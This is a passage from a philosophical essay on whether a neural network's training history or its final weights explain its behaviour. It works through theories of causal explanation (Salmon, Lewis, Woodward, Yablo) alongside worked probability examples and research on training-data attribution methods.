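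Woodward doubts that Salmon's theory can work for complicated systems. Nobody can follow every collision in a gas, so physicists make general assumptions about how fast the molecules move and what forces act between them, and then calculate how the gas behaves as a whole. Saying only that the gas's behaviour somehow results from colliding molecules would be a trivial explanation. Similarly, a record of every change to billions of weights would be unmanageable, and "training produced the weights" would be trivial. Salmon's theory needs a criterion for which parts of the process to mention.

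### Information about a history

David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), proposed that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". In his example, a car crashed because the road was icy, a tyre was bald, the driver was drunk, and another car was coming round a blind corner. Each of these had causes of its own, which are also causes of the crash. The crash's causal history therefore includes the bad upbringing that made the driver reckless and the building of the road.

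For Lewis, one event depends causally on another if, without the second, the first would not have happened or would have been much less probable. An event's causes are all the events linked to it by a chain of such dependence. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, and its weights depend on its training, so the training is part of the behaviour's causal history. On this view, a later cause does not cancel an earlier one. Lewis points out that if the conditions at one moment are enough to produce an event, then so are the conditions at later moments, and possibly at earlier ones. A causal history may therefore go back for ever, but this is not a problem, because an explanation can start at any point in it.

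On Lewis's view, training records can add explanatory information even when they don't change a prediction. In the worked example, someone who knows that a network has w1 gives a probability of 0.82 that its training used the reward. If the records then show that it did, that probability rises to 1, while the probability of a goblin stays at 0.8. The prediction is unchanged, but the person has learned more about the causal history of the goblin, which is what Lewis means by explanatory information. If the person could already tell from the weights that training used the reward, the records would add nothing new, but the reward would still be one of the causes.

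A drawback of this view is that a causal history includes almost everything. Lewis counts the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother among the causes of the crash. The history of a goblin also includes the power supply to the data centre and the births of the engineers' grandmothers. Lewis answers that people who disagree about "the" cause usually disagree only about which part of the history matters for their purposes, which may be the part that someone could have prevented or the part that deserves blame.

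Asking why one thing happened rather than another also narrows the relevant history. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, and the invitation from Monash University, which is in Melbourne, is a good answer to why he went there rather than to Oxford. His liking for places with good philosophy is not, because it would have been part of the history of either trip. Similarly, a reward for creature words may explain why a model mentioned a goblin rather than a teapot, but not why it mentioned a goblin rather than a dragon if the reward favoured dragons just as much.

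This is a reasonable account of how people choose among causes, but it makes the choice depend largely on their interests. Lewis's thesis makes training part of the explanation only in the sense that the grandmothers are part of it. To say that the reward explains the goblins better than a grandmother does, one has to appeal to the contrast in the question or to some further test of relevance.

### What the chalk mark shows

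Even when a process clearly connects two events, many of its features are irrelevant to the outcome. Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, describes a player who chalks her cue, hits the cue ball and sinks the 8-ball. The cue gives the cue ball momentum and leaves a blue spot on it. The ball carries both as it rolls, so both are marks in Salmon's sense, but only the momentum helps to explain why the 8-ball went in. We can't work out which of the two belongs in the explanation just by tracing the process from cue to pocket.

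Salmon had by then revised his theory, replacing marks with conserved quantities such as momentum and electric charge. Hitchcock replies that the rolling ball carries those too, and that its charge is as irrelevant to the shot as the chalk.

The objection applies to training with some force. Each batch of examples changes a large model's weights. The changes from a batch of recipes may last until the end of training, and the model then uses the altered weights when it mentions a goblin. A physical process connects the recipes to the goblin, just as one connects the reward to it. But the recipes do not explain the habit if the model would have mentioned goblins just as often without them.

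So a causal connection is not enough, and a defender of the historical view has to restore some condition of relevance. Hitchcock suggests that processes and probabilities might together determine which causes are relevant. We can adopt this suggestion without bringing back the screening-off rule. We would require that a feature of training make a difference to the outcome when considered alone, and that a causal process connect the two, but not that the feature still make a difference once we know the weights. The reward in the worked example passes this test, and the recipes fail it. We could also tell them apart using James Woodward's approach, which is to ask what would have happened if things had been different.

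### When relevance passes along a chain

Lewis's step-by-step definition makes causation transitive, so if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Suppose a corrupted file ruins a day of training, and the engineers notice and reload the previous day's checkpoint. Without the corruption they would not have reloaded it, and without the reload the finished network would have worked badly. The corrupted file is therefore a cause of the network's good performance under Lewis's definition. Few people would offer it as an explanation, because the network would have worked just as well if the file had not been corrupted.

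Probabilistic relevance is not transitive in general, as an example Salmon quotes from Germund Hesslow shows. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots), but so can pregnancy, which the pills prevent. Taking the pill makes a woman more likely to avoid pregnancy, and avoiding pregnancy makes her more likely to avoid thrombosis. It doesn't follow that taking the pill makes her more likely to avoid thrombosis, because the pill itself can cause it.

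However, relevance does pass along the chain if the middle link screens off the first from the last. Atkinson and Peijnenburg trace the proof to a 1983 paper by Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober, and suspect that Reichenbach already knew the result. In the worked example, the reward raises the probability of a goblin by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which must be positive because both factors are. So when both connections in the chain are positive, the equation that Salmon once used to deny training explanatory value also implies that training is relevant in its own right.

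Atkinson and Peijnenburg also give a formula, adapted from Tomoji Shogenji, that holds with or without screening off:

P(b | h1) − P(b | h0) = σ + κ₁ + κ₀

Here σ is the same product of two differences as before, and represents the influence that passes through the weights. The other two terms measure leaks. For networks with w1, the leak is

κ₁ = [P(b | h1, w1) − P(b | h0, w1)] × P(w1 | h1) × P(w1 | h0) / P(w1)

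and κ₀ is the corresponding term for w0. If the weights screen off the training, both leaks are zero.

A leak can reverse the result. Suppose that developers read the training records and add an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of every network that had the reward, and that this cuts goblins from 80% to 20% in networks with w1 but has no effect in networks with w0. The reward still makes w1 more probable, and w1 still makes goblins more probable (31% against 10%). But σ is now 0.146, κ₁ is −0.196 and κ₀ is zero, so the total is −0.05. Networks trained with the reward mention goblins slightly less often than the others, 19% of the time against 24%. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that relevance can pass along a chain without perfect screening off, as long as both links are positive and the two leaks add up to zero or more.

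The guarantee also assumes that the middle of the chain has only two possible states. Salmon mentions a theorem by Paul Humphreys, that in a two-state chain the signs of the links multiply like the signs of numbers, and adds that this may fail when there are more alternatives. It fails in an example where training can produce three sets of weights and half the runs use the reward. With the reward, training leads to w1 40% of the time and otherwise to w0. Without it, training leads to w1 20% of the time and otherwise to w2. Networks with w1 mention goblins 60% of the time, those with w2 70% of the time, and those with w0 never. The reward makes w1 more probable, and networks with w1 mention goblins more often than the other networks do (60% of the time compared with 40%). Yet only 24% of networks trained with the reward mention a goblin, compared with 68% of those trained without it.

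To learn whether a reward promoted a habit, one has to compare training with the reward to training without it. Finding that the reward promotes certain weights and that those weights promote the habit is not enough, because real networks have an enormous number of possible weights.

### Adding to a complete explanation

Suppose that a feature of training passes these tests. Does mentioning it improve an explanation that already describes how the weights produced the reply? Kinney's *Causal History, Statistical Relevance, and Explanatory Power* discusses a story by Benjamin Eva and Reuben Stern that suggests it does. Ettie asks her father why their football team lost, and he replies that it was fifty points behind when the fourth quarter started. That deficit made the loss almost certain, but Ettie still asks why the team was so far behind. She is satisfied only when her father tells her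 that its best player was injured in the opening minutes.

Kinney proposes a measure on which an explanation scores higher the more its causes raise the probability of the event and the further back they reach. It divides the rise in probability by the sum of the old probability, the new one and a penalty, scaled by a constant α, for staying close to the event. With α = 1 in the worked example, the weights w1 score 0.18, the reward alone scores 0.20, and the two together score 0.25. Adding the reward to the weights raises the score although the probability of a goblin stays at 0.8. Kinney proves that adding earlier causes in this way always raises the score. But because Kinney's measure rewards earlier causes by design, the proof shows that one can value both history and prediction without contradiction and gives no independent reason to value history.

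Michael Strevens gives a more moderate answer in *Depth* (2008). He holds that a good explanation tells the least detailed causal story that still makes the event certain or highly probable, and leaves out whatever made no difference to whether it happened. Such a story can be complete without going back very far, so a description of the relevant features of the weights, the prompt and the calculation could explain a goblin without mentioning the reward. The story can then be extended to earlier causes that made a difference, and Strevens regards extending it as far as possible as a kind of ideal.

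On this view the reward keeps its explanatory value, but an explanation that omits it need not be defective. Lewis would accept the first claim but be less comfortable with the second, because he thinks answers to why-questions are always partial and that, other things being equal, more information about the history is better. Ettie's reaction seems to support him, but she hears about the injury only after asking a new question, why the team was so far behind. We can't tell from her story whether the injury improves the answer to her first question or only answers her second.

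## What interventions on training and on weights reveal

Woodward (1997) argues in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that explaining an outcome means showing how it would have been different if the conditions behind it had been different. For example, saying that Ettie's team might have won if its best player had stayed fit helps explain why it lost.

His main example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. Physicists calculate its strength as

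E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. From the formula we can work out that doubling the charge would double the field, and that moving twice as far away would halve it. The same method gives the field of a wire bent into a circle, and it reveals that copper and iron wires would have the same field. Woodward holds that answers to a range of such questions are both necessary and sufficient for an explanation. John Jones's birth control pills fail the test, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

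### What counts as an intervention

Some what-if questions have misleading answers. If the barometer had not fallen, there would probably have been no storm, because the air pressure would not have dropped either. Woodward therefore considers only changes that come from an intervention. Suppose we want to find out whether X affects Y. Roughly, an intervention on X must meet these conditions:

- The change in X is entirely due to the intervention.
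- The intervention affects Y, if at all, only through X.
- The intervention is not correlated with other causes of Y.

Turning a barometer's needle by hand meets the conditions for an intervention on the needle, and it doesn't cause a storm. Lowering the air pressure would also move the needle, but it doesn't meet the conditions, because pressure affects the weather independently of the needle.

A natural process can also count as an intervention. The conditions for an intervention use causal terms, so they can't define causation in non-causal terms. Woodward accepts this, but points out that we can check the conditions without already knowing whether X causes Y. To check them, we need to know what changed X and what else affects Y.

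*Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward 2018) gives a minimal condition for causation, which is that X causes Y, in given background circumstances, if and only if some intervention that changes X would change Y. Where chance plays a part, the intervention need only change the probabilities of Y. Under this condition, the reward for creature words counts as a cause of how often the model mentions goblins, while the batch of recipes does not, as long as no change to the recipes would alter that frequency.

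The condition is easy to satisfy, since one effective intervention is enough. Woodward also considers a stricter version, which requires every intervention that moves X from one particular value to another to have the same effect on Y. The presence or absence of the reward could count as a cause under the minimal condition but not under the stricter one, because "remove the reward" doesn't specify what the developers should use instead, and some replacements might encourage goblins just as much. Woodward regards neither version as more correct.

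### Changing the training and changing the weights

Whether a cause acts directly or through another variable depends on which variables we list. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a list, if some intervention on X changes Y while we hold everything else on the list fixed. Training is a direct cause of behaviour if the list contains only those two, but an indirect cause once we add the weights.

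In the worked example, if we overwrite the weights of a network that had no reward for creature words, replacing them with w1, it will mention goblins 80% of the time, just like a network that reached w1 through training with the reward. So changing the training has no effect on the behaviour while we hold the weights fixed.

If we leave the training as it was and replace w1 with w0, the rate falls from 80% to 10%. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar intervention on a small network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network had memorised its training examples by about step 800 but did not solve every test problem until step 1,939, a delay known as grokking. The researchers inserted the outer layers of the finished network into copies saved earlier in training, without changing how those copies had been trained. This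 improved the copies' predictions, whereas inserting other combinations of layers made them worse.

Finally, if we change the training and let the weights change with it, the behaviour changes too. In the worked example, removing the reward cuts goblin mentions from 73% to 24%. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, ran a real experiment of this kind on a language model with 152 million weights. They trained it on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic included worked examples, single-step facts, procedures in words, and traces of computer code. The test had 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in training.

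Lee and colleagues took a checkpoint that solved 17 of the 200 and continued training it with one kind of data removed. As a control, they removed the same amount of data at random. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

| Data removed | Problems solved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| Procedures in words | 144 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Single-step facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

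Worked examples clearly made a difference, though perhaps partly because they have the same format as the test. Removing web text raised the score by 15 problems, but it also increased the share of arithmetic in the data from 50% to 57.1%. Because that share also affects the score, the removal was not a clean intervention on web text by Woodward's conditions.

### Permission to leave something out

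Woodward calls a factor conditionally irrelevant if it matters on its own but makes no further difference once we fix something else. Training history (H) is conditionally irrelevant to behaviour (B), given the weights (W), because it meets the three conditions in his definition. Some intervention on W would change B, and so would some intervention on H. But once an intervention has fixed W, further interventions on H that leave W at that value would not change B.

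Woodward's definition of conditional irrelevance, like Salmon's definition of screening off, requires each factor to be relevant by itself. Salmon tests relevance by comparing frequencies, so a barometer passes because its readings are correlated with storms. It fails Woodward's test because intervening on a barometer does not change the weather. Conditional irrelevance therefore applies to training but not to the barometer, whereas the screening-off equation does not distinguish the two cases.

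Woodward introduced the idea to defend explanations that leave out fundamental physics. If a change to the motions of a gas's molecules preserves the gas's temperature and other large-scale properties, it almost never affects how the gas behaves as a whole. His cases, like McClamrock's throttle, concern one system described at different levels. Applying the idea to earlier and later stages of a process extends it in a way that Woodward does not.

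Whether a cause is irrelevant given a later state always depends on what we want to explain. Given a network's weights, its past training is irrelevant to how it will answer a prompt, but still relevant to how another week of training would change it, because that change also depends on the optimizer's momentum.

The idea is also weaker than Salmon's rule. Woodward says that we may leave out the molecules because an explanation in terms of temperature is "no worse" than a molecular one. He doesn't claim that it is better, or that the molecules explain nothing. So even if we can legitimately extend the idea to training, it permits us to leave training out but gives no reason to think that an explanation that mentions training fails.

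Leaving out the molecules is useful because it replaces an enormous number of variables with a few. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who remark that without such simplifications we would have to model a bulldozer's quarks to model the bulldozer. Leaving out training doesn't have this advantage if it leaves us with billions of weights that nobody can interpret.

Woodward thinks an explanation has to show what the outcome depends on, and that being able to derive the outcome in principle isn't enough. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows. Someone who has a network's weights is often in the same position. The deletion experiment by Lee and colleagues, by contrast, shows something the test score depends on.

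The two cases also differ more deeply. Fixing the motions of a gas's molecules already fixes its temperature, so the temperature is not a later event that the molecules bring about. Woodward counts variables as fully distinct only if every combination of their values is logically possible, and he holds that variables which are not distinct cannot cause one another. Training and weights are distinct, because someone could overwrite the result of any training run with any weights. A causal process that could have gone differently connects training to weights, and a description of the weights alone leaves it out. No such process connects the motions of the molecules to the temperature.

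### Two datasets, one weight

A model with a single weight, θ, shows what we lose. Training makes θ equal to the mean of the data, and the finished model prints "high" if θ is above 2.5 and "low" otherwise. Suppose we train one copy on the numbers 1 and 3, and another on 2 and 2. Then we delete the first number from each dataset and train again.

| Training data | Final weight | Output | Weight without the first number | Output without it |
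|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} | 2 | low | 3 | high |
| {2, 2} | 2 | low | 2 | low |

The original models both have a weight of 2 and give the same output, and making the same change to the weight by hand would have the same effect on both. But deleting the first number changes the output of only one. The final weights therefore do not determine which parts of the training made a difference.

Even knowing the training data as well as the final weights is not always enough to work out what a model would have done if trained on different data. Suppose two models are trained on {0, 2, 2, 4}. The first minimises squared error, so its weight settles at the mean, and the second minimises absolute error, so its weight settles at the median. Both weights are 2, and both models print "low". Without the 0, the mean would have been 2.67 and the median still 2, so only the first model would have printed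 "high".

A large network's weights may well contain clues about its training data. But an investigator who used those clues would be reconstructing the training, and would still need to know the objective to work out what different data would have produced.

When we ask whether an example mattered, we also have to specify how we intervene and what we measure. If we replace the 1 in {1, 3} with a 2 instead of deleting it, the mean becomes 2.5 and the model still prints "low". We could also delete the 1 and take one small step from θ = 2 towards the remaining 3, instead of retraining from the start. If that step brings θ to 2.1, the output is again "low". But if we measured θ instead of the printed word, we would find a change in every case.

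Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define the influence of a training example only relative to a behaviour, an intervention on the example, and a training process that produces the alternative model. They tested this on a simple classifier of clothing images for which they could calculate the effects accurately. Ranking examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight. The ranking based on a single training step was almost unrelated to the one based on how the model's best weights would shift. Two such rankings can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different effects.

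### Estimates from the final weights

Retraining a large network once for every example would cost far too much, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the result. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, start from the finished weights. Imagine that an example counts for slightly less in the objective. The slope and curvature of the objective at the final weights indicate how the best weights would shift. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, give the standard estimate, which amounts to this:

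change in weights ≈ (1/N) × C⁻¹ × g

Here N is the number of examples, C is the curvature of the whole objective, and g is the slope of the loss (the error score) for the example we want to remove.

For the dataset {1, 3}, if the loss is half the squared distance to each number, then C is 1 and the slope for the first number is 2 − 1 = 1. Dividing by the number of examples, two, gives an estimated change of 0.5. The estimated new weight is therefore 2.5, which gives the output "low", whereas retraining without the first number gives 3 and "high". The estimate fails because it treats removing half the data as a small change. With a thousand examples, it would divide by 1,000 instead of 999, and the error would hardly matter.

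Even this method needs more than the final weights. We can use it to distinguish {1, 3} from {2, 2} only because someone supplies the first number. It also assumes that training has reached the one best set of weights, which is rarely true of neural networks. The formula does not account for when in training an example appeared.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions pick out the right kind of example. They trained one language model on data that included sentences with some property, such as reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself"), and another on data with all those sentences removed, to confirm that a model learned the property from them. The two models started from the same weights but received their data in different orders, so the removed sentences were not the only difference in their training. On average, the examples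 with high influence scores were relevant to the property, but they did not always have it, and the results varied with the method, the size of the model and the property.

A model may learn about reflexives from related constructions, so a high score for a sentence without a reflexive isn't necessarily an error. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Dai and colleagues in which removing influential sentences of this kind lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

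### Following the training path

Other methods trace an example's effect through the steps of training. This effect can depend on the order of the examples. Suppose that a weight θ starts at 0, that each training example is a number, and that θ moves halfway towards each number in turn. If the data arrive as 1 and then 3, θ goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1.75. If they arrive as 3 and then 1, it goes from 0 to 1.5 to 1.25. Without the 1, θ would end at 1.5 in both cases, so the 1 raises the final weight by 0.25 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if it comes last.

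This approach, called unrolling, starts with the change that an example caused at its own step and calculates how each later step shrank or enlarged it. When the 1 comes first, it moves θ by 0.5, and the next step halves that to 0.25. In a large network, exact unrolling can require storing the weights from every step. Bae and colleagues avoided this with a method called SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and estimates the average slope and curvature in each from saved checkpoints (they used six).

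To test such methods, researchers remove groups of examples, retrain, and measure how well the scores predict the order of the effects. A correlation of 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means chance. In most of their tests, Bae and colleagues found that SOURCE predicted the effects of retraining better than influence functions and other methods, though all of them did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, a simpler method that compares slopes at several checkpoints, when training stopped after three passes through the data, but better when training ran longer. When the researchers trained a network on one dataset and then another, SOURCE also did well at estimating how the first had affected the network's final behaviour.

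In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculated the exact effect of small changes in the data through every step of a training run. They used this to predict the results of retraining without random sets of 1% of the examples. For an image classifier, the predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual results, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance.

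They achieved this partly by asking a narrower question. Most methods estimate how a new model would behave, on average, if trained on different data. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the starting weights and the data order fixed, so they could ask how one particular model would have turned out.

The method can fail over longer runs. When Lee and colleagues applied it to a full run of 30,518 steps on a model with 86 million weights, the running estimate grew by 0.4–0.5% per step until 44.7% of the scores were no longer finite numbers. Limiting the growth gave finite scores, but their correlation with retraining was about 0.2, not clearly better than chance. Over windows of 100 steps in the larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. A simpler method that used the weights from a single checkpoint scored close to zero on the same tests.

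However, the accurate scores did not carry over to other training runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new ranking of individual blocks of text was almost unrelated to the earlier one, with correlations of at most 0.09. But worked examples and single-step facts were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in every run. The importance of worked examples is therefore not specific to one training run, unlike that of individual blocks, and could help explain why models trained in this way learn arithmetic.

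Even an exact record of training doesn't by itself show what would have happened if training had gone differently. *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process* (Pfahler and Morik, 2022) treats a network's final weights as the sum of all the changes made in training, and traces the network's outputs back to the examples behind those changes. Eichin and colleagues go further and divide a prediction exactly among training steps, examples and individual weights. In three small networks, the summed contributions reproduced every classification the network had made.

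But when the 1 comes first, θ ends at 1.75, with 0.5 contributed by the 1 and 1.25 by the 3. Without the 1, θ would have ended only 0.25 lower, because the step towards 3 would have been longer. The accounting is correct, but it doesn't show what removing the 1 would do.

Eichin and colleagues say that they did not design their framework to give causal explanations, and its scores did not predict the effects of removing training examples well. They did about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than another method, TRAK, but none of the methods did well. The scores were more useful for predicting the effects of interventions on weights. When the researchers set the lowest-scoring 70% to 99% of a network's weights to zero, its outputs stayed closer to the original than with a standard method of removing weights.

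In EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, the framework attributed the early improvement mainly to layers that process each word separately. After about step 60,000, the layers that combine information from different words contributed more. This describes the course of training, but someone would have to train the model differently to learn whether the order mattered.

### Facts about training or facts about behaviour

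Someone who thinks the weights fully explain a model's behaviour can accept these results. Both small models print "low" because θ is 2 and the threshold is 2.5. Deleting a number from the training data would have changed one model and not the other, but a defender of this view can say that this is a fact about training, not about what the finished models do.

Research on data attribution gives the reply some support. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, consider an investigator who has a finished model and its training data but cannot repeat the training. They see no clear way for the investigator to "go back in time" and find out what an example contributed. They suggest instead measuring how sensitive the model is to the example, by training it further with and without that example. In their view, researchers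 can study the training algorithm by retraining from scratch and the path that training took by using checkpoints, but only the sensitivity question is mainly about the model that people will use.

They also compared two ways of estimating sensitivity without doing the further training. Estimates based only on slopes were accurate at first but got worse as the further training went on. Influence functions were steadier but never as accurate as the slope-based estimates at their best.

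For a small amount of further training, the slope-based score depends only on the current weights and the example. In the small model, a step towards the number 1 lowers θ from 2 by the same amount whether or not the original data included a 1. The weights therefore determine this kind of sensitivity, which is about the effect the example would have now rather than its effect in the original training.

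The defender's reply has to distinguish sharply between facts about training and facts about behaviour, which is hard to do on Woodward's theory. "Without the first number, the model would have printed 'high'" is a claim about both. By Woodward's minimal condition, a fact of this kind makes the training a cause of the output, and he takes an explanation to consist of answers to questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

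A defender who accepts the theory can still narrow the question from why the model prints "low" to why a model with a weight of 2 prints "low". The model's training does not help answer the narrower question, because every model with that weight prints "low" however it was trained. But someone who asks why OpenAI's model talks about goblins usually has not specified its weights, and may well want to know what would have had to be different in its training for it not to.

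## Whether training or weights are described at the right level of detail

Someone who asks why OpenAI's model talks about goblins would learn little from a printout of its billions of weights. Many of those weights could probably have been slightly different without changing the habit. Philosophers use "proportionality" to mean that a good explanation describes a cause in just enough detail to account for the effect. By that standard, a full list of weights looks far too detailed, which suggests an argument for citing the training instead.

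### Red and scarlet

Stephen Yablo introduced proportionality in 1992 with the example of a pigeon trained to peck at red targets of any shade and at nothing else. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. "It pecked because the target was red" seems a better explanation than "it pecked because the target was scarlet", because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target.

Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* puts this in terms of screening off, which it defines without probabilities. A possible cause x screens off another, y, from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. Red screens off scarlet because the pigeon would still have pecked if the target had been red but not scarlet.

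A proportional cause must pass two tests, which Rubenstein's *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* takes from Yablo (1997). It must be enough for the effect, meaning that it screens off every more specific version of itself. It must also be required, meaning that no more general version screens it off. Red passes both tests because the pigeon doesn't need a particular shade of red but would not have pecked at a target of another colour. Scarlet fails the second test, and "coloured" fails the first.

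Probabilities alone would not settle this case. The pigeon always pecks at red targets, so the probability of a peck is 1 given red, 1 given scarlet and 1 given both. Reichenbach's equation therefore holds in both directions, and by Salmon's definition neither colour screens off the other. If every red target in the experiment were scarlet, the records could not show that the pigeon also pecks at other shades of red. Yablo's definition gives an answer because it concerns what would have happened on this occasion with a different target, whether or not anyone ever used one.

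Yablo wanted to use the idea to address a problem about minds. A headache makes someone wince, but the brain state underlying it seems to do so too. If the person would still have winced even if the same pain had involved slightly different neurons, the pain screens off the exact brain state and is the better candidate for the cause.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with citing "scarlet" as the cause of the peck. Yablo states his principle as a condition on causing, which implies that the scarlet colour did not cause the peck. Others think the claim is misleading, because a speaker who mentions the shade implies that it mattered. Woodward thinks the claim is true, because changing the target from scarlet to blue would have stopped the pecking. But he regards it as a poorer explanation because it omits that other shades of red would also have caused pecking.

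### How much detail to include

Woodward (2010) required, roughly, that each difference in the cause go with a difference in the effect. This rules out a variable whose values are a long list of shades, because most differences between shades don't affect whether the pigeon pecks. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, found a way around the requirement using a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so "because the target was scarlet rather than cyan" satisfies the requirement as well as "because it was red rather than not red".

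*Against proportionality* (Shapiro and Sober, 2012) raises another objection to the idea that a cause must include no more than the effect needs. In their example, which Woodward discusses, a quantity Y depends on a quantity X, and Y equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. The idea implies that X's being 3 is too specific to be the cause, and that we should say instead that X was either 3 or 22. But it seems absurd to deny that X's being 3 caused Y to be 6.

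Woodward accepted that both examples defeat his earlier wording. His replacement, (P*), compares explanations of the same effect that already meet his minimal condition for causation. Other things being equal, we should prefer those that "more fully represent or exhibit those patterns of dependence that hold". The scarlet–cyan explanation does badly because it gives no information about crimson or green. Shapiro and Sober's example is no longer a problem, because the formula linking X to Y represents the whole pattern, even though two values of X lead to the same Y.

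The drawback of this solution is that (P*) allows us to use the broader description, "red or not red", but no longer gives us a reason to prefer it. We can represent the same pattern by recording the target's exact shade and adding a rule that lists which shades lead to pecking. In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) is not entirely convinced that Woodward needed to give up the preference for "red".

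The exact description can even have advantages. Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, imagines a 32-pound picture that falls off the wall because its hook holds only up to 20 pounds. "It weighed more than 20 pounds" gives just the detail needed to explain the fall. But "it weighed 32 pounds", together with the rule that anything over 20 pounds falls, explains it equally well, and we can also use the exact figure to work out the cost of shipping the picture or whether we can lift it. Woodward agrees that when one cause has several effects, we may need to describe it in more detail than any single effect requires.

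A network's weights are an extreme case of this because they affect every answer it gives, so one exact copy of them can be used for questions about goblins, arithmetic and French. But Woodward applies (P*) only to explanations that people can produce. The program computes the behaviour of one set of weights at a time, and nobody can write down a usable rule that sorts all possible sets into those that lead to goblins and those that don't. Without that rule, giving someone the exact weights is like telling them the exact shade of red when they don't know which shades the pigeon pecks at.

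### A hundred random seeds

Suppose developers train 100 networks with a certain regime, meaning a choice of data and rewards, and 100 networks without it. Within each group, they change only the random seed. Some behaviour appears in 98 of the networks trained with the regime and in 2 of those trained without it. No two of the 200 networks end with the same weights, and each network's weights determine whether it shows the behaviour. We pick one of the 98, network 41, and ask why it shows the behaviour.

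The network's exact weights are a cause of its behaviour, but citing them omits that 97 other networks trained under the same regime behave the same way with different weights. The training regime seems to identify what made the difference. On this argument, the exact weights correspond to scarlet and the regime to red.

Yablo's definition of screening off seems to support the comparison. If network 41 had gone through the regime with a different seed, it would have ended with different weights and would almost certainly still have shown the behaviour. So the regime screens off the exact weights in his sense, or very nearly does. It doesn't screen them off in the probabilistic sense, because the probability of the behaviour is 0.98 given the regime alone and 1 given both the regime and the weights.

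However, the weights also screen off the regime in both senses. If someone had copied network 41's weights into a machine that had never run the regime, the copy would have behaved the same way. So under Yablo's definition, each cause screens off the other.

The comparison with the pigeon is also flawed, because being scarlet is a way of being red, but having certain weights is not a way of having had a certain training. Yablo's two tests compare a cause only with more specific and more general versions of itself. Franklin-Hall, like McClamrock, distinguishes two descriptions of one thing, such as a car's going at 50 miles per hour and its going at over 30, from two stages of a causal chain. The pigeon therefore gives us a reason to describe the weights more broadly, but not to replace them with the training.

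### A broader description of the weights

Researchers sometimes find a circuit inside a network, which is a group of connected parts that carries out a particular computation. Suppose that all 100 networks with the behaviour contain a certain circuit, that none of the others do, and that the circuit can occur with many different exact weights. The table compares four possible causes of network 41's behaviour. For each one, it gives the share of networks that show the behaviour, both among those with that feature and among those without it. It assumes that repeating a training run exactly would produce the same weights.

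| Cause cited | Share with the behaviour, feature present | Share with the behaviour, feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| The regime | 98% | 2% |
| The circuit | 100% | 0% |
| Network 41's exact weights | 100% | 50% |
| The exact record of network 41's training | 100% | 50% |

The last two rows have the same result because a complete record of the training, including the seed and the order of every example, is as overloaded with detail as the complete list of weights. The argument for history favored training because it compared a broad description of the training with an exact description of the weights. If we compare two broad descriptions, the circuit does slightly better than the training regime.

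The circuit also screens off the training regime. The two networks that have the circuit but were not trained under the regime show the behaviour, and the two that were trained under it but lack the circuit do not. So screening off holds at the coarser level, as it does for the exact weights, and it holds there in Yablo's sense as well as the probabilistic one.

We can measure how much information about behaviour we lose if we know only a network's training regime and not its weights. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, by Kinney and Lombrozo, discusses a proposal to measure proportionality by how much information, on average, setting the cause gives about the effect. Half of the 200 networks show the behaviour, so our uncertainty about a randomly chosen network is one bit. Knowing its exact weights, or whether the circuit is present, removes that uncertainty, while knowing only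 whether it had the regime reduces it by 0.86 bits. Training affects behaviour only through the weights, so on this measure no description of the training can be more informative than the complete weights.

Kinney and Lombrozo doubt that more information always makes a better explanation. Suppose one brand of cigarettes causes slightly more lung cancer than the others. A variable that distinguishes the brands carries more information, but someone who just wants to avoid cancer should not smoke at all and can reasonably ignore the brand. Developers deciding whether to use the regime are in a similar position. They can choose the regime but can't choose the circuit in advance, and the missing 0.14 bits would hardly affect their decision.

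The circuit's advantage in the table also depends on my defining it to fit perfectly. Suppose instead that it appears in all 100 networks that had the regime and in 10 of the others, but is strong enough to produce the behaviour in only 98 of the first group and 2 of the second. Among networks with the circuit, 98% of those that had the regime show the behaviour, compared with 20% of those that didn't. The circuit no longer screens off the regime, for the same reason that calling Queen Victoria's granddaughter "a carrier or not" did not screen off her father's haemophilia, so a researcher who knew about the circuit would still learn something from the training records.

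Someone could repair the description by specifying how strong the circuit must be. But a repair that says only that the network has weights that produce the behaviour would explain nothing, even though it fits every case perfectly.

### Descriptions that are too broad

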